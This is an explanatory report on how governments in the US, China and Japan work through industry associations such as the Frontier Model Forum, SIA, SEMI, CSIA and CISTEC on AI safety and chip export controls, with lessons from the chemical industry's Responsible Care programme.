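# Industry associations as channels for government policy on AI safety and export controls

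## What industry associations are and why governments work through them

An industry association, or trade association, is a private body of companies in one industry, usually funded by their dues. Associations collect statistics, run conferences and training courses, write codes of practice and put the industry's case to officials and legislators. Governments also use them to carry out policy. An official who wants every large company in an industry to do something can ask the association to announce the policy, run part of it, or punish members who ignore it. In artificial intelligence (AI) and advanced computer chips, governments in the United States, China and Japan have all worked with such bodies, on matters ranging from safety promises to the paperwork for exporting chips.

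The IRS counts trade associations among the "business leagues" that section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code exempts from income tax. The members of a business league must share a business interest, and the league must improve conditions for a whole line of business. It may not do jobs for individual customers as an ordinary firm would, and none of its earnings may go to a private shareholder. A group of companies that merely sell the same brand does not qualify. A league may lobby if the lobbying serves its purpose, but it may then have to tell members how much of their dues went to politics or pay a tax on the amount.

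Several other kinds of organisation resemble industry associations. A lobbying firm sells advocacy to clients, so it can represent a chipmaker one year and that chipmaker's largest customer the next. A technical standards body writes specifications, such as those that let one company's memory work in another's computer, and companies can often use them without joining the body. In a research consortium, companies pool money for laboratory work. Fourteen US chipmakers founded one of the best known, SEMATECH, in 1987, using federal money as well as their own. A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members, checks whether they comply and penalises those that don't, often under a public regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokerage firms, under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Real organisations mix these roles, so what an association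 does in a given case matters more than its label.

### The main bodies in chips and AI

Two large associations represent the chip industry in Washington. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) dates from 1977, and the World Economic Forum's *Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA)* describes it as a platform for the US industry's position on trade and technology. It represents 99% of the US industry by revenue, according to *Testimony of David Isaacs* (Isaacs, 2025), which the association's vice president for government affairs gave to the Senate Finance Committee. SEMI has a wider membership that includes makers of the machines and materials used in chip factories. It works across borders, with trade shows in both Taipei and Delhi on its September 2026 calendar, and has a US policy strategy for the same year.

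China's counterpart to SIA is the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA), which works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) started in 2017 with the backing of several Chinese ministries, and its secretariat is in an MIIT research academy. In December 2024, AIIA published safety commitments from 17 Chinese AI companies.

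Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Controls (CISTEC), founded in April 1989, helps companies comply with export rules. It is a foundation with associated members, but it does much of what an industry association does, including passing the views of business to the government.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the main association of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced it on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The week before, President Biden had met seven AI companies, including these four, to seek voluntary safeguards and discuss future regulation (AIwire, *Frontier Model Forum*). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the FMF said that both had to show a record of building safety measures into their development work. The FMF's *Annual Report FY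 2024-2025* (2025) shows the same six companies holding the board seats.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the criteria for joining. A company must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, disclose how it evaluates and reduces those risks, and have review processes that can delay or suspend a launch. It must also support outside research and commit money for at least three years. These entry criteria include no penalty for a member whose practices later fall short of them.

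The Frontier Model Forum's founders first defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, so a company could fail the test as soon as a rival released a better model. Under the current, looser definition, a model qualifies if it outperforms, on common benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum says it broadened the definition to admit more companies with something to contribute.

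Fees from the member companies fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure averages about half a million dollars per member, which is very little for companies of this size. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by the four founders and several philanthropic donors. The board members in 2025 came largely from the policy side of their companies. Anthropic sent its head of global affairs, and OpenAI sent its head of national security policy. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds to guide strategy, but in its current governance summary the Forum lists only an executive director, Chris Meserole, and an operating board of member representatives.

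### Promoting, implementing and enforcing

An association *promotes* a policy when it urges members to follow it. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its rules on chip exports to China, CSIA and three other Chinese associations warned Chinese companies that American chips were no longer safe or reliable. They advised companies to be cautious about buying the chips, but the advice was not legally binding.

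An association *implements* a policy when it carries out part of it. CISTEC, for example, prepares the worksheets that Japanese exporters use to check whether a product is on the control list, and it tests and certifies their staff. The Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry, not CISTEC, decides who may export, according to *What is CISTEC* by the Japanese vendor TIMEWELL.

To *enforce* is to punish members who do not comply. FINRA can fine a brokerage firm or expel it, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The FMF claims no such power. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body that might have that power, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes SAFA as modelled on FINRA.

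Going from implementing policy to enforcing it is a much bigger step for an association than going from advising to implementing. A company can ignore advice and may welcome a worksheet, but if it is fined, it will ask who gave its competitors the right to do that.

### Export controls and why they cover chips

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. US controls serve national security, foreign policy, competitive trade and efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Export Controls*, Texas A&M University-Kingsville's guide for its staff. The State Department handles arms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties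 that nobody may send controlled US items to without a licence.

The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces dual-use controls to the Cold War, when NATO chose in the early 1950s to rely on "force multipliers", better equipment that would make up for smaller armies. That strategy fails if the other side can buy the same equipment, so the Western allies had to restrict a good deal of ordinary industrial technology. They coordinated their national rules through CoCom, an informal forum dating from 1949.

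The case for controlling advanced chips follows the same reasoning. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised processors, which armed forces and intelligence agencies can also use for weapons design, code-breaking and surveillance. Very few companies can make these chips or the machines needed to produce them, so a handful of governments can restrict the supply, which they could not do with a published algorithm. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences to send the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China.

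Officials who write an export control on chips have to decide what speed and memory bandwidth should trigger it, and find out whether a foreign company already sells an equivalent chip. Many of the people who can answer these questions work for the companies the rule would restrict, which is one reason officials talk to industry associations.

### What each side gets out of it

CISTEC is the clearest example of how a government gains expertise by working through an association. Its committees of company specialists study how advanced a technology is, whether a control on it would be workable, and whether buyers could get it elsewhere, and CISTEC gives the results to the Japanese government. A ministry that hired its own engineers instead would have to outbid the chip industry for them and keep their knowledge up to date.

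Working through an association usually offers a government both speed and low cost. CSIA and its partners responded to the American rules of December 2024 within a day, whereas a statute might have taken a year or more. Members also fund their association, so a government that relies on the FMF for a set of good practices gets them without appropriating money. However, because members pay the staff, they have a say in what the staff work on.

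Associations can also do work abroad that would count as diplomacy if a ministry did it. CISTEC runs export control seminars for other Asian countries, sends specialists overseas and maintains contacts with industry bodies in Europe and North America. Companies that would be wary of a foreign official may be happy to attend a talk by a fellow exporter.

Working through an association also gives a government deniability. When CSIA warned buyers off American chips, Beijing issued no order that Washington could challenge as a trade restriction. How much protection this gives is uncertain, because a government can be held responsible for what private companies do if it presses them hard enough. In 1988 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade rules of the time, found that Japan had unlawfully restricted chip exports through informal guidance to its chipmakers,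 although no Japanese law compelled them to obey.

Companies join industry associations partly to gain influence, which the associations advertise. The Semiconductor Industry Association offers one class of membership to supply-chain companies that want "a larger voice" on its public policy work. Companies also join to agree on uniform rules. An AI developer that delays a model for extra safety tests loses customers to its rivals unless they delay too. Developers can negotiate a shared rule through an association, although competition law limits what rivals may agree on. The third motive is to avoid legislation, since companies with a working voluntary scheme can argue that a statute is unnecessary. The FMF was founded a week after the White House meeting, which is consistent with that motive but also with a sincere wish to cooperate on safety.

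Government and industry therefore influence each other through the same association. CISTEC, which describes itself as a "linkage channel" among industry, government and academia, teaches companies what the rules require and tells the government which rules companies find unworkable. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is closer to a lobbying group. *Winning the Chip Race* (2025), its agenda for policymakers, asked the government to streamline environmental regulation and permits, among other things.

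The FMF says that it does not lobby, although its tax status would allow it to. Yet the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members…* (Confino, 2023) introduced it as possibly the first true AI lobby. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists five formal comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, one of them on the national AI Action Plan, and testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. Both descriptions can be accurate, because US lobbying disclosure law excludes testimony to congressional committees and responses to an agency's published request for comments. An association can therefore do a fair amount to shape policy without lobbying in the legal sense. If officials put a policy out through an association, the association will probably propose changes to it.

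### When associations obey: four accounts

Why an association of self-interested companies would do what a government wants depends partly on the country. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism*, arrange political systems by whether the state outlaws organised groups, tolerates them, shares public space with them or controls them. In the more strictly liberal systems, groups may lobby parliament provided they claim no right to make binding decisions themselves. The United States is close to that description, though FINRA is a large exception. CISTEC seems closer to sharing public space with the state, and the Chinese associations seem closer to being controlled by it. State control largely explains why an association obeys, but it is harder to explain why an association that could refuse cooperates.

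Streeck and Schmitter (1985), in *Community, market, state : and associations?*, gave the classic account of associations, treating them as a fourth source of social order next to the community, the market and the state. They used the term "private interest government" for an arrangement in which a group regulates its own members, with the state's licence and help, in a way that serves a public purpose. In exchange for official standing and a role in writing the rules, the association secures compliance that the state's own inspectors could not. Members accept this discipline because they expect direct regulation to be worse. On this account, an association obeys, and makes its members obey, when the state can credibly threaten to step in and members cannot simply leave. If either condition fails, the association returns to ordinary lobbying.

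Ayres and Braithwaite, in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), start from the single company. Their "enforced self-regulation", which reworks an article that Braithwaite published in 1982, goes as follows:

1. The government requires each company to write rules that fit its own operations.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back.
3. The company's own compliance staff do most of the monitoring, and the regulator checks on them.
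4. The state punishes violations of the approved rules as it would violations of law.

A chapter in the collection *Regulatory Theory* credits the 1982 article with recognising how much businesses contribute while still leaving the state a central role in norms, monitoring and enforcement. People often stretch the term "enforced self-regulation" to cover trade bodies, but Ayres and Braithwaite used "co-regulation" for rules that an industry association runs under government oversight. Frontier AI developers already write their own safety frameworks, but these would count as enforced self-regulation only if a regulator had to approve them and could punish a breach.

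Their prediction about obedience comes from the "enforcement pyramid", a series of responses that begins with persuasion and warnings, then moves to civil penalties and finally to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. Most cases should end with persuasion or warnings, because everybody knows that harsher penalties can follow. Regulatory Frontlines, in *Brief book review* (2020), adds that the regulator must have the severe response available and be willing to use it, a condition that people tend to forget. *Responsive Regulation*, on Braithwaite's website, lists research that he regards as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence and a 2016 study of disclosure rules. Those two concern companies that face a public regulator, so they offer only indirect support for leaving persuasion and warnings to an association.

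Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about capture, in which the supervising body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Their remedy, "tripartism", would give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the same standing to sue.

Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl study what a government can do without threats. Their *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015) examines bodies, such as United Nations agencies, that have goals but few powers of command. Such a body "orchestrates" when it enlists a willing intermediary to influence a third party and supports it with money, information, public endorsement or access. The method is indirect because the orchestrator works through someone else, and soft because the intermediary may walk away. Delegation, by contrast, legally transfers a public power to another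 body, and the original holder can usually supervise and revoke it. An orchestrated association cooperates when it already wants roughly the same outcome as the orchestrator and needs what the orchestrator can give, and it stops cooperating when their goals diverge.

The same four scholars later described a "governor's dilemma" in all these arrangements. A government picks an intermediary for its competence, but a competent intermediary is hard to control, and tight control tends to make it less competent. When an AI association knows more than its ministry, that knowledge makes it both useful and hard to check.

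If Streeck and Schmitter or Ayres and Braithwaite are right, an official should approach an association while a bill is moving, and the voluntary scheme will weaken once the bill dies. If the orchestration theorists are right, the official should instead focus on finding a body that already shares the goal. The founding of the FMF in July 2023 is consistent with either view, because regulation was a real prospect and the companies also professed a safety aim of their own. A better test is how members behave after the threat of regulation recedes, on an issue where safety costs them money.

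### Accountability

These theories all concern whether the association answers to the state. Whether anybody answers to the public is a separate question. Most later writers follow the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, who defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a meeting of members. Consequences need not follow every time, but they must be possible. Publishing information is not enough on its own, because readers who can neither question the actor nor act on the answers are not a forum.

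By this definition, the FMF is fully accountable to its six member companies but only partly accountable to the public. It explains some of its work in its annual report, and the House subcommittee that heard its testimony in June 2026 could ask questions. But the subcommittee had no direct power over the Forum's staff or budget. The member companies have power over both, through the board and the fees they pay. Limited accountability to the public is normal for a private association and causes little trouble as long as the association confines itself to its members' own business.

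Accountability can be lost when an association carries out a government's policy. Suppose a ministry privately asks an association to warn companies against using a foreign supplier. If a legislator questions the minister, the minister may say the industry acted on its own, and the association does not have to explain itself to the legislature. This deniability attracted the ministry to the association, but it also means that no one has to answer publicly for the decision.

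## How to tell whether an association speaks for its members or for the state

A minister who says that an industry acted on its own may be telling the truth, because companies often want the same thing as their government. To judge the claim, an outsider needs evidence of whose view the association was giving. The following steps rely mostly on public information:

1. Find out who controls the association. Who can register it, choose or veto its leaders, pay for it and close it down? Its charter, its accounts and the law on associations usually hold the answers.
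2. Compare its statement with what the government and other associations published around the same time. Did the statement follow a government act within hours? Does it share phrases with other bodies' statements?
3. Work out whether the advice would cost the association's own members money if they took it.
4. Look for occasions on which the association opposed its government in public.

Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others. State control of an association shows only that officials could instruct it, not that they did. A fast response is weak evidence of state involvement, because independent associations also respond quickly. SIA (2022), for example, commented on the American chip controls of 7 October 2022 on the day they came out. Shared wording suggests that somebody coordinated the statements, but it doesn't identify who. An association funded by its members' dues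 rarely volunteers advice that loses them money, so such advice is a much better sign of state involvement. Public opposition to the government is good evidence of independence, but the lack of it proves less, since an association may prefer to argue with its ministry in private.

### Four Chinese statements on one day

The Chinese warnings of December 2024 are a good test case because their full texts are available in English. On 2 December BIS added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List. Asia Times reported that it also imposed controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. The next day, the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers, the China Association of Communication Enterprises and the Internet Society of China joined CSIA's warning. The four bodies had about 6,400 member companies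 between them, according to Reuters' *US chips are ‘no longer safe,’ Chinese industry bodies say*.

*Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, translates the statements. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's statement is time-stamped 5:55 p.m. Beijing time (4:55 a.m. in Washington). Reuters noted that the four statements appeared in quick succession and called the response a rare case of coordination.

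All four associations advised caution in buying American chips. CSIA, the carmakers' association and the communications association wrote that the chips were no longer safe or reliable. The Internet Society of China made the weaker claim that American policy had "shaken the industry's trust and confidence" in the chips, so press summaries in which all four call them unsafe are slightly too strong. None of the associations described a technical fault. CSIA complained that the controls had disrupted American companies' own supply chains and raised their costs, which is a reason to doubt that chips will be delivered rather than whether they work. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which may explain some of the vagueness.

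Besides giving similar advice, the associations for carmakers, communications companies and internet companies all accused Washington of broadening the concept of national security and wrote of shaken trust and confidence. A single translation team can make texts look more alike than they are, but three separate drafts would be unlikely to share this much by chance. Some of the language also resembled the government's. On the same day that a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the United States of "maliciously suppressing" China's technological progress, the carmakers' association wrote of a malicious effort to "blockade and suppress China". Association staff could have picked up such phrases from official newspapers, so the wording is evidence of coordination but doesn't prove that a ministry sent out a draft.

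That day, China's Commerce Ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as diamond, and announced stricter checks on the end users of graphite. These orders were binding and could hurt American manufacturers directly. Tom Nunlist of the consultancy Trivium China told Reuters that the mineral ban was much more important than the associations' warnings, which he thought companies might take as "soft advice".

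Whether members stood to gain or lose from the advice depends on the association. CSIA's members make chips and gain customers when buyers avoid American ones, so CSIA had a commercial reason to issue the warning whether or not an official asked. Carmakers, telecom operators and internet companies buy chips. A carmaker that drops an American supplier has to find another part, test it in the vehicle and perhaps pay more for it, so it is harder to see why the buyers' associations would recommend this without encouragement from the state. But they may have had their own motive, since buyers who had just watched Washington cut off 140 companies might want to depend less on American parts. The advice was also mild enough for members to ignore without penalty.

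None of the four criticised Beijing, but two asked it to act. CSIA called for government support for reliable chip suppliers, which is ordinary lobbying for its members. The communications association called for a security investigation of the supply chains behind critical information infrastructure. Its members run much of that infrastructure, so the investigators would presumably look at their purchases. The request makes more sense as support for something Beijing already wanted to do than as lobbying for members.

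Nobody seems to have shown that the warnings led members to buy fewer American chips. Asia Times wrote at the time that it was unclear whether they would, and Nunlist expected the market to decide. Later sales figures would not settle the question, because Beijing was also pushing American chips out by other means. After a cybersecurity review in 2023, it barred the American memory maker Micron from selling to key domestic industries. In October 2024 another industry group, the Cybersecurity Association of China, called for a review of Intel's products. A purchasing manager who remembered Micron might have read the December advice as a hint of what the government would do next, and cut orders for that reason.

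The case for state direction is fairly strong for the buyers' associations and weaker for CSIA, whose members stood to gain. Wang Feiyun, a Beijing columnist quoted by Asia Times, thought using industry groups was smart because it would shield Beijing from a trade complaint. His remark shows how one Chinese observer understood the episode, but it isn't evidence that the state gave an order.

### How the Chinese state supervises associations

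CSET says in the note to its translation that the Communist Party controls every industry association in China, and that readers should therefore take the coordinated statements as the concerns of the Chinese leadership. The law supports the claim about control, at least on paper.

A Chinese association must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs or one of its local counterparts. Traditionally it also needed a supervising body, usually the ministry for its industry, to sponsor the registration and oversee its work. Many associations grew out of ministries. DBW (2015), a Chinese news site, reported that retired officials ran some of them and acted more like "semi-government regulators" than leaders of an industry.

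In July 2015 the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered associations to separate from the ministries. China Development Brief's *Plan to “decouple” industry associations and chambers of commerce* lists organisation, functions, finances, management, and Party and foreign affairs as the areas to separate. An association would keep its own accounts and lose any administrative function without a basis in law. State financing was to stop by 2018, according to China Economic Review's *Trade associations told to cut government ties, register as NGOs*.

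Over the next three years the government separated 422 national and 5,318 provincial associations and set the end of 2020 as the deadline for the rest. China Daily described the separated associations as more than half of all industry associations, but China Economic Review reported that China had nearly 70,000 at the end of 2014, so the share probably covers only national and provincial bodies with official ties.

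Separation from a ministry did not make an association independent of the state. According to China Development Brief, the Ministry of Civil Affairs said at the time that the associations would not necessarily fall outside its control. A December 2016 circular, which Xinhua (2016) summarised, barred officials from taking pay for serving in associations and also called for stronger Party organisations inside them.

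The authorities tightened the system considerably in 2026. The main document is a set of "Opinions" from the Party's and State Council's general offices, dated 1 November 2025 and published on 13 April 2026. The full text is in Xinhua's *关于推动行业协会商会深化改革的意见* (2026). It covers most of what an outsider would want to know about control:

- Party departments for social work review candidates for an association's leadership and put political criteria first. The Party organisation inside the association takes part in major personnel decisions, and its leaders and the association's Party-member managers are to hold posts on both sides.
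- Associations must report major matters to the authorities, who are to watch their fees, finances, foreign exchanges and ideological work more closely. Bodies that handle public affairs on the state's behalf, or that have some coercive or monopoly power, face more frequent inspections.
- The authorities will merge associations that overlap and speed the exit of those that have stopped working or whose industry is shrinking. They will favour new ones in strategic industries.
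- Associations are to discipline members who break their rules by naming them, suspending them or expelling them.

Other new rules let officials act on this. China's Ministry of Civil Affairs' *社会团体年度检查办法* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires civil affairs officials to inspect associations every year. They check whether an association has followed state policy, who leads it and where its money comes from, and the association must submit an account of its Party work with the inspection. According to LexisNexis' *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026), a State Council decree that took effect on 17 March lets a ministry ask a court to have an association's affairs wound up, and lets the registration authority strike an association off at the request of other authorities if the association cannot handle the procedure itself.

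The state also still has some financial influence, even though it has stopped funding associations that have separated from it. Under the Chinese Ministry of Civil Affairs' *社会组织评估管理办法* (2026), the ministry and its local counterparts use a five-step scale to grade associations that apply, and those in the top three grades are encouraged to take on government contracts. CTILS's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* explains that new regulations allow associations to report supply-chain security threats to the authorities and in certain cases require them to.

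Most of these rules came after the statements of December 2024, so they are not evidence of what bound CSIA when it issued its warning. But the Party organisations and the civil affairs ministry's powers already existed. An association's charter is a good place to start, because it normally names the registration authority and the body that leads the association's Party work.

Research suggests that Chinese associations vary more in practice than they do in law. In *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), the political scientist Scott Kennedy compared the steel, consumer electronics and software industries. He found that companies actively lobbied officials, both directly and through associations, and that the associations' independence varied considerably by industry. The 2026 Opinions also leave room for associations to represent their members, since they are to pass on members' "reasonable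 demands" promptly and take part in drafting laws and policies for their industry.

Officials even worry that associations have too much power of their own. China had more than 100,000 associations and chambers of commerce by the end of 2024, according to the AI-generated summary that accompanies Caixin's *China's Industry Groups Must Serve the Market* (2026), and critics deride some of them as a "second government". The Opinions include rules against associations founding companies that compete with their own members, which would be unnecessary if associations merely relayed orders.

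Kennedy's work is two decades old and predates the current tightening. It shows that an association under Party supervision can still press for tax relief or a better technical standard, but not that it could publicly reject Beijing's response to American sanctions. CSET's reading is therefore reasonable for the December statements, which concerned a confrontation between governments, but would be a poor rule for everything a Chinese association publishes.

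### The same test on two American lobbies

SIA answered the Chinese associations in time for Reuters to include the reply in its report. SIA said that calls to limit purchases of American chips were "unhelpful" and that claims the chips were unsafe or unreliable were "simply inaccurate". It also repeated its view that export controls should be "narrow and targeted" and asked both governments to avoid further escalation. SIA was defending American products against a Chinese campaign, as Washington would have wished, but it was also reminding Washington that the industry wanted fewer restrictions.

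No US government agency approves the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) or can merge it with another association. The tax authorities could revoke an association's tax exemption, which would cost it money but not close it. SIA's member companies pay its dues, and not all of them are American. In its 2022 statement, SIA claimed to represent nearly two-thirds of chip companies outside the United States. SIA's support for narrow export controls closely matches its members' commercial interest, because narrow controls would let them sell more.

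SIA has also publicly disagreed with administrations of both parties. During President Trump's first term, SIA (2019) complained that each volley in the trade dispute with China made semiconductor companies "wince". In July 2023, under President Biden, it asked the government to "refrain from further restrictions" until it had consulted industry and experts about their effects. The White House National Security Council replied that it had tailored its actions carefully to technology with national security implications, according to Silicon UK's *US Chip Group Warns Against More China Sanctions*.

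Even so, SIA's tone is usually polite. It accepted the security aim of the October 2022 controls, and SIA (2023) praised the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production, before discussing restrictions. Companies that need export licences and hope for subsidies have good reason not to anger the government. Washington can therefore influence what SIA says without any formal power over it, but SIA still objects when its members' sales are at stake.

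SEMI's recent lobbying is a reason to look closely at which members an association represents. SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026) reported that memory prices had risen sharply over the previous year because of demand from AI data centres. On 1 July 2026 SEMI wrote to the secretaries of state, the treasury, war and commerce. In the letter, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), SEMI begins by strongly supporting the Trump administration's AI policy and ends by thanking the administration for its leadership. In between, it warns against "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions".

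The warning was a response to a political threat. At least one legislator in Washington was interested in making memory producers put American customers first, according to a Bloomberg report that El Espectador's *Escasez de chips* carried in Spanish. SEMI argued that the industry was already responding, and cited its own forecast that spending on equipment for memory factories would rise 29% to $52 billion in 2026. It asked for the tax credit for chip factories to be extended and broadened, and for help with permits. It also suggested tax credits for consumers who faced higher electronics prices. Taxpayers would then cover part of the price increase, and memory makers could keep charging market prices.

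The letter's compliments required no sacrifice from SEMI's members, so they are weak evidence of whether SEMI is independent. The letter's requests are better evidence, and they favoured the members. SEMI represents more than 3,000 companies, and El Espectador lists Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, the three largest memory makers, among them. Memory makers gain from high prices and from the freedom to choose their customers, and equipment makers gain when memory makers spend the proceeds on new factories.

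Companies that buy memory had asked for something else four weeks earlier, when a coalition of associations wrote to the treasury and commerce secretaries about an "urgent imbalance" in the market. The cable industry's association, NCTA, published the letter as *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026). The coalition asked for coordinated action with industry to address the imbalance, according to the Telecommunications Industry Association's summary, *Industry Coalition Letter on Memory Shortage*. SEMI is clearly independent of the government on this issue, but it does not speak for the companies that pay the higher prices, so an official who had heard only from SEMI might have mistaken the sellers' view for that of the whole industry.

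### Shared interests and unused control

Under this test, a shared interest can look like an instruction. Mobile World Live reported that CSIA and SIA both criticised American chip controls in the same week of July 2023. CSIA even argued, as an American lobbyist might have, that the controls could jeopardise the competitiveness of the US semiconductor industry. Nobody would conclude that one government had directed both associations, because Chinese companies wanted to buy and American companies wanted to sell. If SIA had said nothing that week, an observer could easily have taken CSIA's criticism for a message from Beijing.

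A state that can control an association does not always do so. Even an association with a Party organisation and vetted leaders publishes statistics, runs training and answers members' questions. For instance, CSIA's 2025 notice on how to determine a chip's country of origin gave importers information they needed, whatever part the ministry played in it. Judging each statement separately is therefore safer than giving the association a single label.

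A government can also control an association without giving it instructions. A president who owes the job to a Party department can usually guess what the department would like, and may do it without being asked. There would then be no document for a journalist to find, and the president might honestly say that the decision was the association's own. Outsiders can distinguish this from sincere agreement only when the government's wishes conflict with the members' profits, and an association that fears its government may hide that conflict.

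An official or reporter can gather some of the missing evidence by asking several members, separately, whether anyone consulted them before the statement came out, who drafted it and whether they have changed anything since. The four Chinese associations could not have polled 6,400 companies in under a day, but SIA could not have polled all its members before its same-day comment in 2022 either. For a rapid statement, it is more useful to check whether it follows a position that members had already settled through a committee or board. SIA had been asking for narrow controls for years before December 2024. An association deserves more scrutiny if it suddenly gives its members advice that is expensive to follow, with no earlier discussion among them.

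## Deciding whether to use an association: what earlier industry bodies achieved

An official who knows whom an association speaks for still has to decide whether to trust it with a public task. The best guide is the record of earlier bodies that tried to make an industry behave better. Four are especially useful: those in chemicals, nuclear power, the American industrial codes of the 1930s and mail-order DNA. The evidence on chemicals is the strongest, because economists could compare companies that joined the industry's programme with those that didn't.

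### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry responded in 1985 with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main US association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the US industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company hurt even the careful ones. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations and found them only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

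Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for what companies had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by the time of the study it had expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

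King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. They studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting each emission by its toxicity and comparing each plant's emissions with those of others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Neither of the study's two statistical models showed any benefit from membership. In one, members improved more slowly than non-members. In the other, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was not statistically significant.

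The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same decade, so the association could have credited the programme with a big improvement. Even a simple comparison with non-members can mislead. An early version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and plant size, fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. That advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for which companies had chosen to join.

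To make that allowance, they needed something that would push a company into the programme without directly changing emissions at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but that pressure would not by itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up its sister plants. The economists tested that assumption, but it could still be wrong.

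The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of reductions. One explanation is that members could show regulators and neighbours a respected label, so they had less reason to spend money on cutting pollution.

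The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year. A second method gave only 0.66, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but both methods found one. Members may have mainly followed the advice that saved them money, which would explain the difference from the pollution result. An explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions.

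Critics blamed the poor pollution results on the lack of outside checks, and the association changed the programme. In 2002 an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). Outside certification became mandatory for members in 2005. Andrew King, a co-author of the 2000 study, later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise".

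Later studies of certification are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a modest effect because of noisy data. Still, they give reason to doubt that adding an auditor will fix a weak scheme, since an auditor can certify that a company has a management system even if the company pollutes as much as before.

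### INPO and the nuclear industry

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the American nuclear industry more than Bhopal frightened the chemical companies. In October, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict public regulation. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

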